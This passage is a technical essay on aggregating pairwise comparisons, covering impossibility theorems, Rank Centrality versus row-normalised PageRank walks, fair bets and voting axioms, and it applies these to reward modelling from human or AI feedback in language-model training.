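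Altman and Tennenholtz construct a family of rules, called recursive in-degree, that satisfy this axiom and ranked independence. In the simplest version, the page with more voters ranks higher. If two pages have equally many, the rule compares the vote counts of their strongest voters, then of those voters' strongest voters, and so on. Each page therefore has a sequence of vote counts, which the rule compares like the digits of a decimal number. In the four-page graph 2, N's sequence begins 3, 2, 3, 2; K's begins 2, 3, 2, 3; and M's begins 2, 2, 3, 2, so the order is the same as before. In graph 1, K, L and M each have an endless sequence of twos, so they tie. This removes the contradiction, because none of K's voters now outranks both of M's.

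The rule is quick to compute, but it discards much of what makes transitivity attractive. In graph 1, it treats K and M alike, even though one of K's voters has no support and each of M's voters has two voters. It also ranks a page with two unsupported voters above a page whose only voter is the best in the graph.

Systems that can produce a separate ranking for each participant have another way to avoid the impossibility, since Altman showed that adapted versions of both axioms are compatible in that setting.

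### Approval voting as the only independent rule

Ranked independence leaves very few rules if voters must also count equally. Altman and Tennenholtz add *positive response*, which requires that if a page ranks at least as high as another and gains a vote, it then ranks strictly higher. They prove that approval voting is the only ranking system that satisfies ranked independence, positive response and anonymity. The result also holds if either neutrality or Arrow's own independence condition replaces anonymity. Neutrality means that if two pages exchange all their incoming votes, they also exchange places in the ranking.

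The proof for anonymity starts with any comparison profile and builds a graph in which two pages, v and w, fit it. Each voter of v or w has a counterpart, a page with no incoming or outgoing links. If each voter exchanges ballots with its counterpart, v and w keep the same number of voters, but the new voters have no incoming links, so they all tie. Positive response then ranks the page with more voters higher. Anonymity implies that the exchange did not change the order of v and w, so the page with more voters also ranked higher in the original graph. Ranked independence extends this result to every other graph with the same profile.

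The version of recursive in-degree above satisfies ranked independence and positive response but differs from approval voting, so it must violate anonymity. It uses voters' ranks only to break ties, but even that treats voters unequally.

### How the result differs from Arrow's theorem

PageRank avoids the conflict on peer graphs by violating independence, much as the Borda count avoids the conflict in Arrow's theorem for elections. The two impossibility results differ in strength, because a dictatorship satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, while no rule satisfies both transitivity and ranked independence.

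The theorems also have different causes. Arrow's voters can rank three or more options in any order, but a page can only approve of another page by linking to it or withhold approval by not linking. Arrow's problem does not arise with such two-level ballots, and approval voting satisfies his independence condition together with anonymity, neutrality and positive response. Altman and Tennenholtz restricted votes to two levels for this reason. If they had allowed full rankings as ballots, Arrow's reasoning alone would have led to an impossibility. With two levels, the conflict comes entirely from letting a voter's rank affect the value of its vote.

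Arrow's independence condition depends only on the ballots. K and M have the same voters in both graphs, so it would require the same order in both, which transitivity immediately rules out. Ranked independence is more permissive because it allows the order of K and M to change when the ranks of their voters change. This distinction would make no sense in an ordinary election, where, unlike on a peer graph, the result does not rank the voters. The theorem shows that even ranked independence is incompatible with transitivity.

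### When the voters are annotators

The theorem does not apply directly to comparison graphs, because both axioms refer to the ranks of voters and annotators have none. One could treat each edge from loser to winner as a vote, so that an option's voters are the rivals it has beaten. The proof would still be valid, but transitivity would be a poor requirement. It depends only on incoming links, so two options with the same wins would have to tie even if one had lost to ten more rivals.

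A similar conflict arises when a method ranks the annotators as well as their answers. In *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, Singleton and Booth (2022) study methods that jointly estimate which claims to believe and which sources to trust. Suppose annotators S and T give different labels to one image. On a second image, T agrees with two other annotators and S disagrees with all three. If a method judges each image separately, the labels for the first image tie, and T's label wins on the second. T has then made better claims overall and should count as more reliable than S. But then T's label for the first image should rank above S's, which contradicts the tie. Singleton and Booth respond by rejecting the requirement to judge each image separately.

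Even if nobody ranks the annotators, comparison graphs have an impossibility theorem of their own. Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, considers two axioms:

- Independence of irrelevant matches requires that a comparison between two options not affect the order of two others.
- Self-consistency requires an option to rank at least as high as another if it did at least as well against opponents that rank at least as high. If any of its results was better or any of its opponents stronger, it must rank strictly higher.

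Suppose annotators compare answer 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. Answer 4 beats answer 3, and the other comparisons are ties. Self-consistency requires 4 to rank above 2, because both tied with 1 and only 4 beat 3. It also requires 1 to rank above 3, because both tied with 2 and only 3 lost to 4. Answers 1 and 2 each tied twice, but 1 faced the stronger opponents, so it must rank above 2. If 3 had beaten 4 instead, 2 would have to rank above 1. The order of 1 and 2 therefore depends on a comparison that involved neither of them.

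The Bradley–Terry model has the same dependence. Fitted to these four results, with a tie counting as half a win for each side, it gives answer 1 a 64% chance of beating answer 2, although their only direct comparison was a tie. Reversing the result between answers 3 and 4 gives answer 2 the 64% chance instead.

The conflict disappears with three options, or when annotators compare every pair equally often, as the 23 voters did in the earlier example. Ranking by wins minus losses then satisfies both axioms. Feedback on a language model's outputs covers only a small part of the possible pairs, so its developers must weaken or drop one of the axioms. Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence. On incomplete data, wins minus losses remains independent but gives no credit for facing strong opponents, a serious weakness in chess tournaments where players face different opponents.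 The least squares method, which chooses scores whose differences best fit the recorded results, is self-consistent and keeps a narrower form of independence. Under this form, comparisons between options outside a group cannot change the order within it if every member has been compared with each outside option equally often.

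## Random walks on comparisons and the effect of normalisation

A random walk that moves from losers to winners on a comparison graph also gives credit for facing strong opponents. The winner can depend on whether the walk mostly stays at an option that rarely loses, as in Rank Centrality, or always moves on, as in PageRank.

### The Rank Centrality walk

Suppose 120 voters rank three options. Fifty rank A over B over C, one ranks A over C over B, and 69 rank B over C over A. B beats A by 69 to 51 and C by 119 to 1, so B is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. A also loses to C by 69 to 51, so A is the Condorcet loser.

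At each step of Rank Centrality, the walk randomly picks one of the other two options and one of the 120 ballots. If that ballot ranks the other option higher, the walk moves there. Otherwise it stays put. From A, it moves to B with probability 1/2 × 69/120, or about 29%, moves to C with the same probability, and stays 42.5% of the time. From B, it moves to A 21% of the time, almost never moves to C, and stays 78% of the time.

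Annotators rarely compare every pair, so Negahban and colleagues define the walk for any connected comparison graph. Call two options rivals if annotators compared them at least once. The probabilities are:

- P(i, j) = a(i, j) / m, for each rival j of option i
- P(i, i) = 1 − [sum of a(i, j) / m over all rivals j of i]

Here a(i, j) is the share of comparisons between i and j that j won, and m is the largest number of rivals any option has. The divisor m is the same for every option, so the chance that the walk leaves an option is proportional to the sum of that option's loss shares against its rivals.

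An option's score is its share of the stationary distribution. The walk leaves A with probability 0.575 and enters it with probability 0.2125 from either B or C, so A's share x must satisfy 0.575x = 0.2125(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.27. B gets 0.62 and C gets 0.11.

### Why the walk recovers Bradley–Terry strengths

Negahban and colleagues chose these probabilities to suit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that annotators' choices follow the model and that there are so many comparisons that the observed shares equal the true probabilities. Then a(i, j) = w(j) / (w(i) + w(j)). Now suppose the walk spends time at each option in proportion to its strength. The flow from i to j is then proportional to

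w(i) × P(i, j) = w(i) × w(j) / [m × (w(i) + w(j))]

Swapping i and j leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow from j to i is the same, a property called detailed balance. Because these flows cancel for every pair of options, no option's share changes from one step to the next. The strengths therefore form a stationary distribution, which is unique because the graph is connected.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, use three teams, F, G and H, with strengths 4, 2 and 1. F beats G in two thirds of their matches, so a walk at F moves to G at a rate of 1/3, and a walk at G moves to F at a rate of 2/3. Since the walk spends twice as much time at F as at G, the flows between them are equal. The scores are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, in proportion to the strengths.

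This argument holds even if annotators did not compare every pair. Average win rates are less reliable in that case, because an option wins more often if it happened to face weak rivals. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit Bradley–Terry scores, gives slightly different scores from Rank Centrality when the data do not fit the model exactly. Fitted to the 120 ballots, maximum likelihood gives A 0.21, B 0.64 and C 0.14, the same order as Rank Centrality.

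### How many comparisons it needs

With a limited number of comparisons, the observed shares are noisy and so are the scores. Negahban and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. They assume that there are n options, that each pair has a probability d/n of being selected, and that annotators compare each selected pair k times. Each option then has about d rivals and takes part in about kd comparisons. The bound is

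relative error ≤ 8C × b^(5/2) × √(log n / (kd))

The relative error is the distance between the estimated and true score vectors, divided by the length of the true vector. The number b is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest, and C is a constant that sets the confidence level. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 10n^(−C/8) if d ≥ 10C² log n and kd ≥ 128C²b⁵ log n.

Quadrupling the comparisons per option therefore halves the bound. The error tends to zero if the total number of comparisons grows faster than n log n. If pairs are selected at random and the total grows more slowly than n log n, no method can work, because the graph will probably split into separate parts, with no comparisons between options in different parts. For 1,000 options, n log n is about 6,900, while there are 499,500 possible pairs.

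These figures show how the need for data grows, not how much data to collect. For 1,000 options and 99% confidence, C must be 8, so the theorem would require each option to have more than 4,400 rivals, but only 999 exist. The range of strengths also matters a great deal, since b^(5/2) is already 316 if the best option is ten times as strong as the worst. Negahban and colleagues treat b as a constant and suggest removing any option so strong that it would win almost every time.

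If pairs are not selected at random, the bound also depends on the graph's spectral gap. The gap measures how quickly a random walk that moves to each rival with equal probability becomes independent of its starting point. If annotators mostly compare answers within two large groups and make only a few comparisons between them, the gap is small and many more comparisons are needed. Anyone who can choose the pairs should therefore spread them so that no group is nearly cut off.

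In simulations with 400 options and a strength ratio of 10, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood, and its error fell in proportion to 1/√k, as expected from the theorem. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) showed that Rank Centrality and a version of maximum likelihood that penalises extreme scores are both optimal for identifying the K best options. The reasons to choose Rank Centrality over maximum likelihood are therefore simplicity and speed rather than accuracy.

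### The row-normalised walk

PageRank without restarts handles the same data differently. It rescales the probabilities of leaving each option so that they add up to one:

P(i, j) = a(i, j) / [sum of a(i, k) over all rivals k of i]

The walk now leaves every option at every step, even one that almost never loses. Of the 52 votes that B lost in the 120-ballot example, 51 went to A, so the walk moves from B to A 98% of the time. A thus receives nearly all of B's score, although most voters prefer B to A. The result puts the Condorcet loser first:

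| Option | Share of votes lost | Rank Centrality | Row-normalised walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| B | 21.7% | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| C | 70.8% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Restarts do not repair this. With a decay factor of 0.85 and equal starting weights, the scores are 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23.

A simple formula connects the two walks. Write π(i) for the Rank Centrality score of option i, and L(i) for its rate of losing, the sum of a(i, k) over all its rivals. In the stationary distribution, the flow out of i equals the flow in:

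π(i) × L(i) = sum of π(j) × a(j, i) over all rivals j of i

Now let s(i) = π(i) × L(i). The equation becomes

s(i) = sum of s(j) × a(j, i) / L(j) over all rivals j of i

This is the equation for the row-normalised walk, so that walk's score is proportional to the Rank Centrality score multiplied by the rate of losing. The fourth column of the table is the product of the second and third, rescaled.

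One can also see this by counting visits. The two walks visit the options in the same order on average, but Rank Centrality also counts the time spent waiting at each one. In the example, it stays at B for 4.6 steps per visit, at A for 1.7 and at C for 1.4. Row normalisation discards this waiting time, which is longer for options that lose less often.

Suppose there are only two options, X and Y, and 99 of 100 voters prefer X. The row-normalised walk always moves to the other option, so X and Y tie. Rank Centrality gives X a score of 0.99 and Y a score of 0.01.

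When there are three or more options, every pair is compared equally often, and the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the row-normalised walk ranks the options correctly but understates the gaps between them. For teams F, G and H, it gives 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 instead of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Unequal numbers of comparisons can also make the ranking wrong. Hamilton and colleagues imagine that F and G play each other 15 times but each plays H 90 times, with the same win rates as before. If each edge carries the number of wins, as is usual when people apply PageRank to matches, H comes first with 0.43, ahead of F with 0.30 and G with 0.26. H won only 48 of its 180 matches, but it played so many that F and G each lost to it more often than to each other.

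Using shares instead of counts solves that problem, but an option with more rivals still has a higher rate of losing, and so a higher score than its strength warrants. This helps to explain why the row-normalised walk's error persisted in the simulations by Negahban and colleagues, no matter how often annotators compared each selected pair. With more data, the walk's scores converge to each option's strength multiplied by its rate of losing.

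The same researchers also tried the methods on a *Washington Post* poll that asked readers which of two political figures or groups, from a list of 67, had the worse year. When they deleted some of the pairs at random, the row-normalised walk's ranking changed about as little as Rank Centrality's. But this test compares each method with its own ranking of the full data, so a method that consistently makes the same mistake can still do well.

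### A champion who loses a thousand times as often

Was and Skibski use tennis to show that row normalisation ignores a player's total number of defeats. If PageRank puts a player first in the network of matches, the edge multiplication axiom implies that multiplying all of that player's defeats by 1,000 changes nobody's PageRank. The player still ranks first, despite now having lost more matches than anyone else.

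It follows that a published PageRank list of tennis players would be the same if the champion had lost almost every match. This is hard to accept in a measure of skill, although it does not show that any published list is wrong. The same happens with the 120 ballots. If B's 51 losses to A become 51,000 and its single loss to C becomes 1,000, the row-normalised scores computed from counts stay at 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22, whereas B's score under Rank Centrality falls from 0.62 to 0.03.

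This insensitivity is useful on the web, where a page's outgoing links are recommendations of other pages and their number is not evidence of the page's own quality. In a comparison graph, however, an outgoing edge is evidence against the option it leaves, and dividing by the number of such edges discards that evidence.

### Fair bets

Slutzki and Volij describe the same contrast in terms of betting. Give every option a price. Someone who bets on option i receives j's price each time i beats j, and pays i's own price each time i loses. The prices are fair if every bet breaks even:

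price(i) × losses of i = sum of price(j) × wins of i over j, for all rivals j

The fair-bets method ranks options by these prices. For the 120 ballots, prices of 0.270 for A, 0.617 for B and 0.113 for C are fair. A bet on A collects B's price for each of A's 51 wins over B and C's price for each of A's 51 wins over C, a total of 37.2. It pays A's price for each of A's 138 losses, which also comes to 37.2.

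These prices equal the Rank Centrality scores because voters compared every pair equally often. If annotators compare some pairs more often than others, the two methods can differ, because fair bets uses the number of wins and Rank Centrality uses the share of a pair's comparisons that each option wins. A pair compared a hundred times then counts for more under fair bets than a pair compared once.

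The form of the invariant method that Slutzki and Volij study ranks options by the total amount each bet pays out. In the example, these totals are 37.2 for A, 32.1 for B and 19.2 for C, which are proportional to the row-normalised scores. A high total can come from a high price or from frequent losses. A has the highest total, even though its price is less than half of B's, because a bet on A pays out more often.

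Slutzki and Volij characterise fair bets by three axioms. *Uniformity* requires a tie when all options have the same number of wins and the same number of losses. *Neutrality* requires the tie to survive if two options then play further matches and each wins half of them. *Inverse proportionality to losses* requires that multiplying all of an option's losses by a number divide its score, relative to the others, by that number. If the tennis champion loses 1,000 times as often, the champion's score relative to every other player's falls to a thousandth of what it was. The invariant method satisfies the opposite principle, under which such a change has no effect.

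They also give a second characterisation, with two axioms. *Reciprocity* requires that if there are only two options, their scores are in the same ratio as their wins. *Consistency* requires that the relative scores of the remaining options stay the same when an option is removed and its wins over each rival pass to the options that beat it, in proportion to how often each did so.

On this basis, Slutzki and Volij recommend the invariant method for web pages and fair bets for tournaments. They argue that referring to another page does not harm a page, whereas a player who does not win a match has lost it. Annotators' comparisons of AI outputs resemble matches, because when an annotator prefers one answer, the other loses. The argument therefore favours fair bets or Rank Centrality over PageRank.

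Without restarts, the two kinds of score are easy to convert into each other. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* proves that, if the data fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, dividing each option's score from the plain walk by its number of losses gives exactly the Bradley–Terry strengths. The statistician H. E. Daniels had noticed the connection by 1969, and several researchers have rediscovered it since. A decay factor below 1 introduces restarts, which destroy detailed balance, so the conversion is no longer exact. If each pair among F, G and H plays 15 times, a decay factor of 0.85 yields strengths in the ratio 3.8 to 1.9 to 1 instead of 4 to 2 to 1.

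### Where Rank Centrality can go wrong

Dividing by losses does not always stop a single surprising result from having too much influence on the walk. Hamilton and colleagues describe a tournament in which five teams, A to E, each play one another once. The alphabetically earlier team wins every match, except that E beats A. The row-normalised walk puts E level with A at the top, because A's only defeat was against E and so the walk always goes from A to E. Rank Centrality and fair bets move E down to third, still above C, which won two matches to E's one and beat E directly. Maximum likelihood ranks the teams by number of wins and puts E joint last.

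*Paired comparisons analysis* also supports maximum likelihood. It tests ranking methods for general tournaments, including fair bets and least squares, against a list of axioms, and Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood is among those that perform best.

Rank Centrality also treats one win out of one as equal to a hundred out of a hundred. When Negahban and colleagues applied it to the 2002 NASCAR racing season, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second among 83 drivers, although each had entered only one of the 36 races. They suggest adding one imaginary win to each side of every comparison, so that one win out of one counts as 2/3 and a hundred out of a hundred as 101/102. The addition matters even more when an option has never lost, because the unmodified walk can't leave such an option, and all other options that lead there score zero.

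### A comparison of aggregators in AI-feedback training

*Voting with the Graph*, by researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests several ways to turn a language model's comparisons into rewards. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 1,000 user queries. For each query, the model wrote a small group of answers, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged every pair within the group. An aggregation method turned these judgements into a score for each answer, and training made the model more likely to give answers that scored above their group's average. The researchers trained each version five times with different random seeds.

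Their own method, Topological Consensus Rewards, targets cycles in the judge's preferences. It puts the answers in an order that agrees with most of the judgments, discards those that conflict with this order, and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The table shows average scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult queries on which GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers.

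| Aggregation method | Overall | Code | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 49.1 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Win rate | 51.6 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 58.8 |
| Method labelled "Rank Centrality" | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Plackett–Luce (Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood) | 51.5 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| HodgeRank (least squares) | 52.5 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 58.4 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 | 53.2 | 47.2 | 58.3 |

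Overall scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so the new method's lead over HodgeRank could easily be due to chance. Removing a random judgment from each cycle did no better than leaving the cycles alone (51.6), and reversing one did slightly worse (51.0). In a group without ties or cycles, the new method and plain win rates give identical training signals, because wins minus losses rises in step with wins. With four answers per group, the researchers found cycles in only 5–9% of cases across several judges, which leaves limited room for improvement.

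In the table, Rank Centrality did worse than every other aggregator and lowered the model's writing score by more than five points. This may not count against Rank Centrality, because the algorithm printed in the study's appendix is a different method. It normalises the rows, as PageRank does, and moves from winners to losers. If the judge consistently ranks four answers from first to last, the printed algorithm gives them rewards of 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48, so the worst answer earns the most. Rank Centrality with one imaginary win on each side gives 0.40, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.14.

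The code the researchers ran may differ from the printed version. Training on reversed rewards should have made the model worse at everything, yet its maths score was the highest in the table. Correcting the direction would still leave the row normalisation, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well Rank Centrality itself works as a source of rewards. The error bound would not have applied to the experiment either, because it concerns large numbers of options and the judge compared only a handful of answers.

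The bound also assumes that judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model, and judgments by language models may not. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that decide which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. They regard Rank Centrality as a natural way to combine such decisions. As a check, they measured consistency by how few groups of three cases formed a cycle. In data simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, consistency rose steadily with the number of cases. In the judgments of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models it levelled off, even though the rankings from separate runs agreed more and more. A stable ranking can thus come from inconsistent judgments. Llama's judgments contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

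## Testing random walks against the axioms of voting

The error bound for Rank Centrality assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that there is a true order to find. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) proves that least squares also converges to an optimal ranking under this condition. Annotators with different values need not fit the model, and then there may be no true order to recover. One can still ask whether the ranking respects their votes in the way a good voting rule would. Four axioms make this question precise:

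- *Pareto* requires that if every voter prefers X to Y, X rank above Y. It is another name for unanimity.
- *Majority consistency* requires that an option rank first if more than half of the voters put it first.
- *Condorcet consistency* requires that a Condorcet winner rank first whenever one exists. It implies majority consistency, because a majority's favourite beats every rival.
- *Independence of clones* requires that adding a clone, a near-duplicate that voters rank next to the original, not change the winner, except that the clone may win in the original's place.

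### Unanimous preferences

Rank Centrality satisfies Pareto when every voter ranks every option on a fixed list. Suppose all voters prefer X to Y. A voter who ranks Y above some third option Z must then rank X above Z too, so X does at least as well against Z as Y does. As before, π is an option's score, a(i, j) is the share of voters who prefer j to i, and L is an option's rate of losing. In the stationary distribution, the flow out of each option equals the flow in:

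π(X) × L(X) = π(Y) + [sum of π(Z) × a(Z, X) over all Z]

π(Y) × L(Y) = [sum of π(Z) × a(Z, Y) over all Z]

Only the first line has a term for the flow between X and Y, since no voter prefers Y to X. Each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term in the second line, so

π(X) × L(X) ≥ π(Y) × (1 + L(Y))

Y also has the higher rate of losing, because it always loses to X and loses to each Z at least as often as X does. The inequality can therefore hold only if X has the higher score. *Convergence Voting* (Bana, Jamroga and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument for a voting rule that coincides with Rank Centrality when every voter compares every pair.

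The one exception is when every voter ranks the same option, or the same group of options, above all the rest. The walk never leaves that group once it enters, so X and Y tie at zero if neither belongs to it. Adding one imaginary win to each side of every comparison breaks the tie in X's favour.

The guarantee does not hold when each annotator compares only some of the pairs. Suppose there are four answers, X, Y, Z and W, and a different annotator judges each pair. X beats Y, Y beats Z and W, Z beats W, and both Z and W beat X. Everyone who compared X with Y preferred X, but Rank Centrality gives Y a score of 0.4 and X only 0.2.

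### A majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 100 voters rank three options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 49 | B | C | A |

More than half of the voters put A first, and A beats each rival by 51 to 49. Rank Centrality still ranks B first, with a score of 0.54 to A's 0.34 and C's 0.12, so it violates both majority and Condorcet consistency. A loses 98 of its 200 comparisons, while B loses only 52 because it beats C by 99 to 1. The Borda count also ranks B first, with 148 points to A's 102.

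The balance equations provide a weaker guarantee when voters compare every pair. With n options, a Condorcet winner always scores more than 1/n and a Condorcet loser less, so a Condorcet loser cannot come first. The row-normalised walk does not guarantee even this, since it ranked the Condorcet loser first in the 120-ballot example.

Bana and colleagues defend the walk's violation of Condorcet consistency. In their example with 20 voters, C beats B by 11 to 9 and A by 12 to 8, while B beats A by 16 to 4, but the walk ranks B first. Four of the nine voters who prefer B to C place A between them, and none of the eleven who prefer C to B do. Bana and colleagues take this as evidence that B's supporters care more about the difference between B and C. The inference is reasonable if placing A between them is a meaningful sign of how much voters care, but the same votes would provide no such evidence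 if A were not on the list.

The example also shows how much influence a few voters can have when comparisons are incomplete. If only five of the 20 voters compare A with B, and they split 4 to 1, Rank Centrality still elects B, because it uses each pair's vote shares, not the number of votes. The rule Bana and colleagues propose treats the missing votes as indifference and elects C.

Rank Centrality often agrees with the Borda count, but it gives less weight to results against weak options. In another of their examples, 15 of 25 voters prefer C to B, and all 25 prefer B to A. The Borda count elects B if at least six of the ten voters who prefer B to C rank C last. Rank Centrality elects B only if at least nine do. The Borda count gives a win over A the same weight as any other win, but the random walk spends little time at A, so beating A adds little to an option's score.

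### Edges that record majorities

One way to satisfy Condorcet consistency is to change what the edges record. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) runs PageRank on a graph with a single edge between each pair of options, pointing from the loser to the winner and weighted by the margin of victory. A Condorcet winner has no edge to any rival, so a walk without restarts eventually reaches it and stays there. To separate options that form a cycle, *BallotRank* also lets each option keep some of its score, with more kept by options that have won by large margins.

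With a decay factor below 1, the method could in theory fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. Todd and Volić tested it on 18,345 online polls and real elections that had a Condorcet winner, using four decay factors between 0.5 and 1, and it ranked that winner first every time. In another 16 real elections, which had no Condorcet winner, it agreed with three established rules only six times. Todd and Volić consider this an advantage because their method uses more of the information in the ballots.

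The method gains Condorcet consistency but gives up *monotonicity*, which requires that an option not fall in the ranking when some voters move it up their ballots and change nothing else. In an example with 12 voters, one option loses to two rivals by four votes each and passes them equal amounts of score. Two voters then move it up, so that it ties with one of these rivals. The other rival now receives all of that score and overtakes the option, which falls from second place to third.

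Rank Centrality is monotone when voters rank every option. Moving X up a ballot makes the walk more likely to enter X and less likely to leave it. Between two visits to X, the walk visits each rival no more often than before, so no rival's score can rise relative to X's. Bana and colleagues call their rule non-monotonic, but their stricter definition also lets voters reorder the other options.

In *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution*, Brandt and Fischer (2007) also discard the margins and record only which option beats which. From each option, the walk moves with equal probability to any option that beats it. They take the limit as the decay factor approaches 1, so a Condorcet winner always comes first. They prove that when there is no Condorcet winner, the top option is always "uncovered", meaning that no rival both beats it and does at least as well against every other option. However,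 the top option need not be a winner under the Copeland rule.

Brandt and Fischer's method is not monotone, although they also call its monotonicity obvious in a September 2007 draft of the paper. Suppose A loses to B and C, B loses to C and D, C loses to E and F, E loses to A and B, and D and F lose only to A. All other pairs tie. The walk visits A most often, 14 times for every 12 visits to C. If A now beats B instead of losing to it, C takes the lead with 12 visits for every 11 to A. As in Todd and Volić's example, row normalisation causes the failure, here by sending all of A's score to C, the only rival that still beats it.

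### Near-duplicate answers

To test independence of clones, take another 100 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 47 | A | C | B |
| 49 | B | C | A |

A is again the majority's favourite, and this time Rank Centrality also puts A first, narrowly, with 0.3423 to B's 0.3419. We then add a clone of C, which half the voters rank just above C and half just below. B moves ahead of A, by 0.262 to 0.258, although no voter has changed how they rank A, B and C.

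This happens because B gets 53 votes against C while A gets 51, and the clone of C makes this advantage count twice. As the number of clones grows, the ratio of A's score to B's approaches the ratio of their odds of beating C. In the limit, their direct contest no longer matters, however large A's majority over B. The Borda count has the same weakness. A and B tie at 102 points before the clone is added, and B leads by 155 to 153 afterwards.

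Clones affect the row-normalised walk and Rank Centrality differently. Brandt and Fischer start from a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie. When they duplicate C, the row-normalised walk splits C's score between the two copies, which drop below A and B, while A and B still tie. Rank Centrality, applied to the same majority results, gives B 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, because B now beats two rivals.

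Near-duplicates are a practical problem when ranking a language model's outputs. If a developer samples several answers to one prompt, some will often make the same point in different words. The number of near-duplicates depends on the model and its settings, not on the annotators, and it can change during training as the model concentrates on fewer kinds of answer. Two developers could therefore consult the same annotators about the same kinds of answer and get different winners. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training also has this problem because it ranks answers as the Borda count does.

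If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, clones do no harm, because a clone has the same strength as the original and the other options' scores keep their ratios. The problem arises when annotators disagree in ways that the model cannot represent.

Todd and Volić list two rules that satisfy independence of clones: ranked pairs and the Schulze method, which compares options through chains of majority victories. Their own method violates it. In one of their examples, cloning the winner moves another option into first place. A developer can also merge near-duplicates before ranking, but then someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to be merged.

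### Rewards that depend on features

Rank Centrality gives each option on a list its own score, but a reward model computes all scores from shared parameters, so it can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear rewards, where an output's reward is a weighted sum of its features.

Their proof uses three outputs and a near-copy of each. In the version below, 60 voters give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and 40 voters give them weights of −1 and 0. Each voter ranks the outputs by the resulting scores.

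| Output | Features | Score for 60 voters | Score for 40 voters | Fitted linear reward | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 | 0.231 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 | 0.198 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.171 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0.150 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.162 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.088 |

All 100 voters prefer C′ to C, the larger group for its second feature and the smaller group because it has less of the first, which they dislike. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons gives the two features weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, which put C above C′. The fit depends mostly on pairs with very different features, where the majority favours the first feature. C and C′ are so similar that even a unanimous vote between them hardly affects the weights.

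The result also violates *pairwise majority consistency*. This axiom requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the rule must return that ranking. Here the majority ranking is that of the 60 voters.

More data would not help, because the example already uses every voter's complete ranking. Another standard loss function would not help either, because the theorem covers a broad family of convex losses. Ge and colleagues show that replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority label restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto. They prove that no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy Pareto when rewards are linear. Sometimes no set of weights can reproduce the majority ranking, so the rule must overrule some majority, and the directions alone do not show which majorities are unanimous.

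They therefore propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which works as follows:

1. Count how many rivals each option beats in a majority vote.
2. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that reverse no unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the option with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking.
4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first place fixed, and continue down the list.

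In the example, this gives A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, as the majority wants. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and that moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose. Solving a series of small linear programs finds the ranking efficiently.

The rule is presented as a theoretical contribution, with no claim that it trains better models. It inherits the Copeland rule's sensitivity to clones. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie, but adding a clone of C that ties with C gives B two wins and each of the others one.

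The theorem about loss functions does not apply to Rank Centrality itself. In the example, Rank Centrality satisfies Pareto by scoring C′ well above C, but it violates pairwise majority consistency by placing C′ above B′. The Pareto guarantee can be lost when a developer trains a reward model to imitate the walk's scores. A least-squares fit of a linear reward to the logarithms of the scores in the last column gives weights of about 0.24 and 0.09 and again puts C above C′. It remains unproved whether some other way of fitting a reward model to these scores would always preserve Pareto.

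### One annotator per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on human feedback works so well despite violating so many axioms. They argue that the problem changes because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of outputs and that the reward model can give each output any score. An output's average win rate then depends only on how many rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it gets the highest reward. If the labels form a consistent ranking, counting wins reproduces it.

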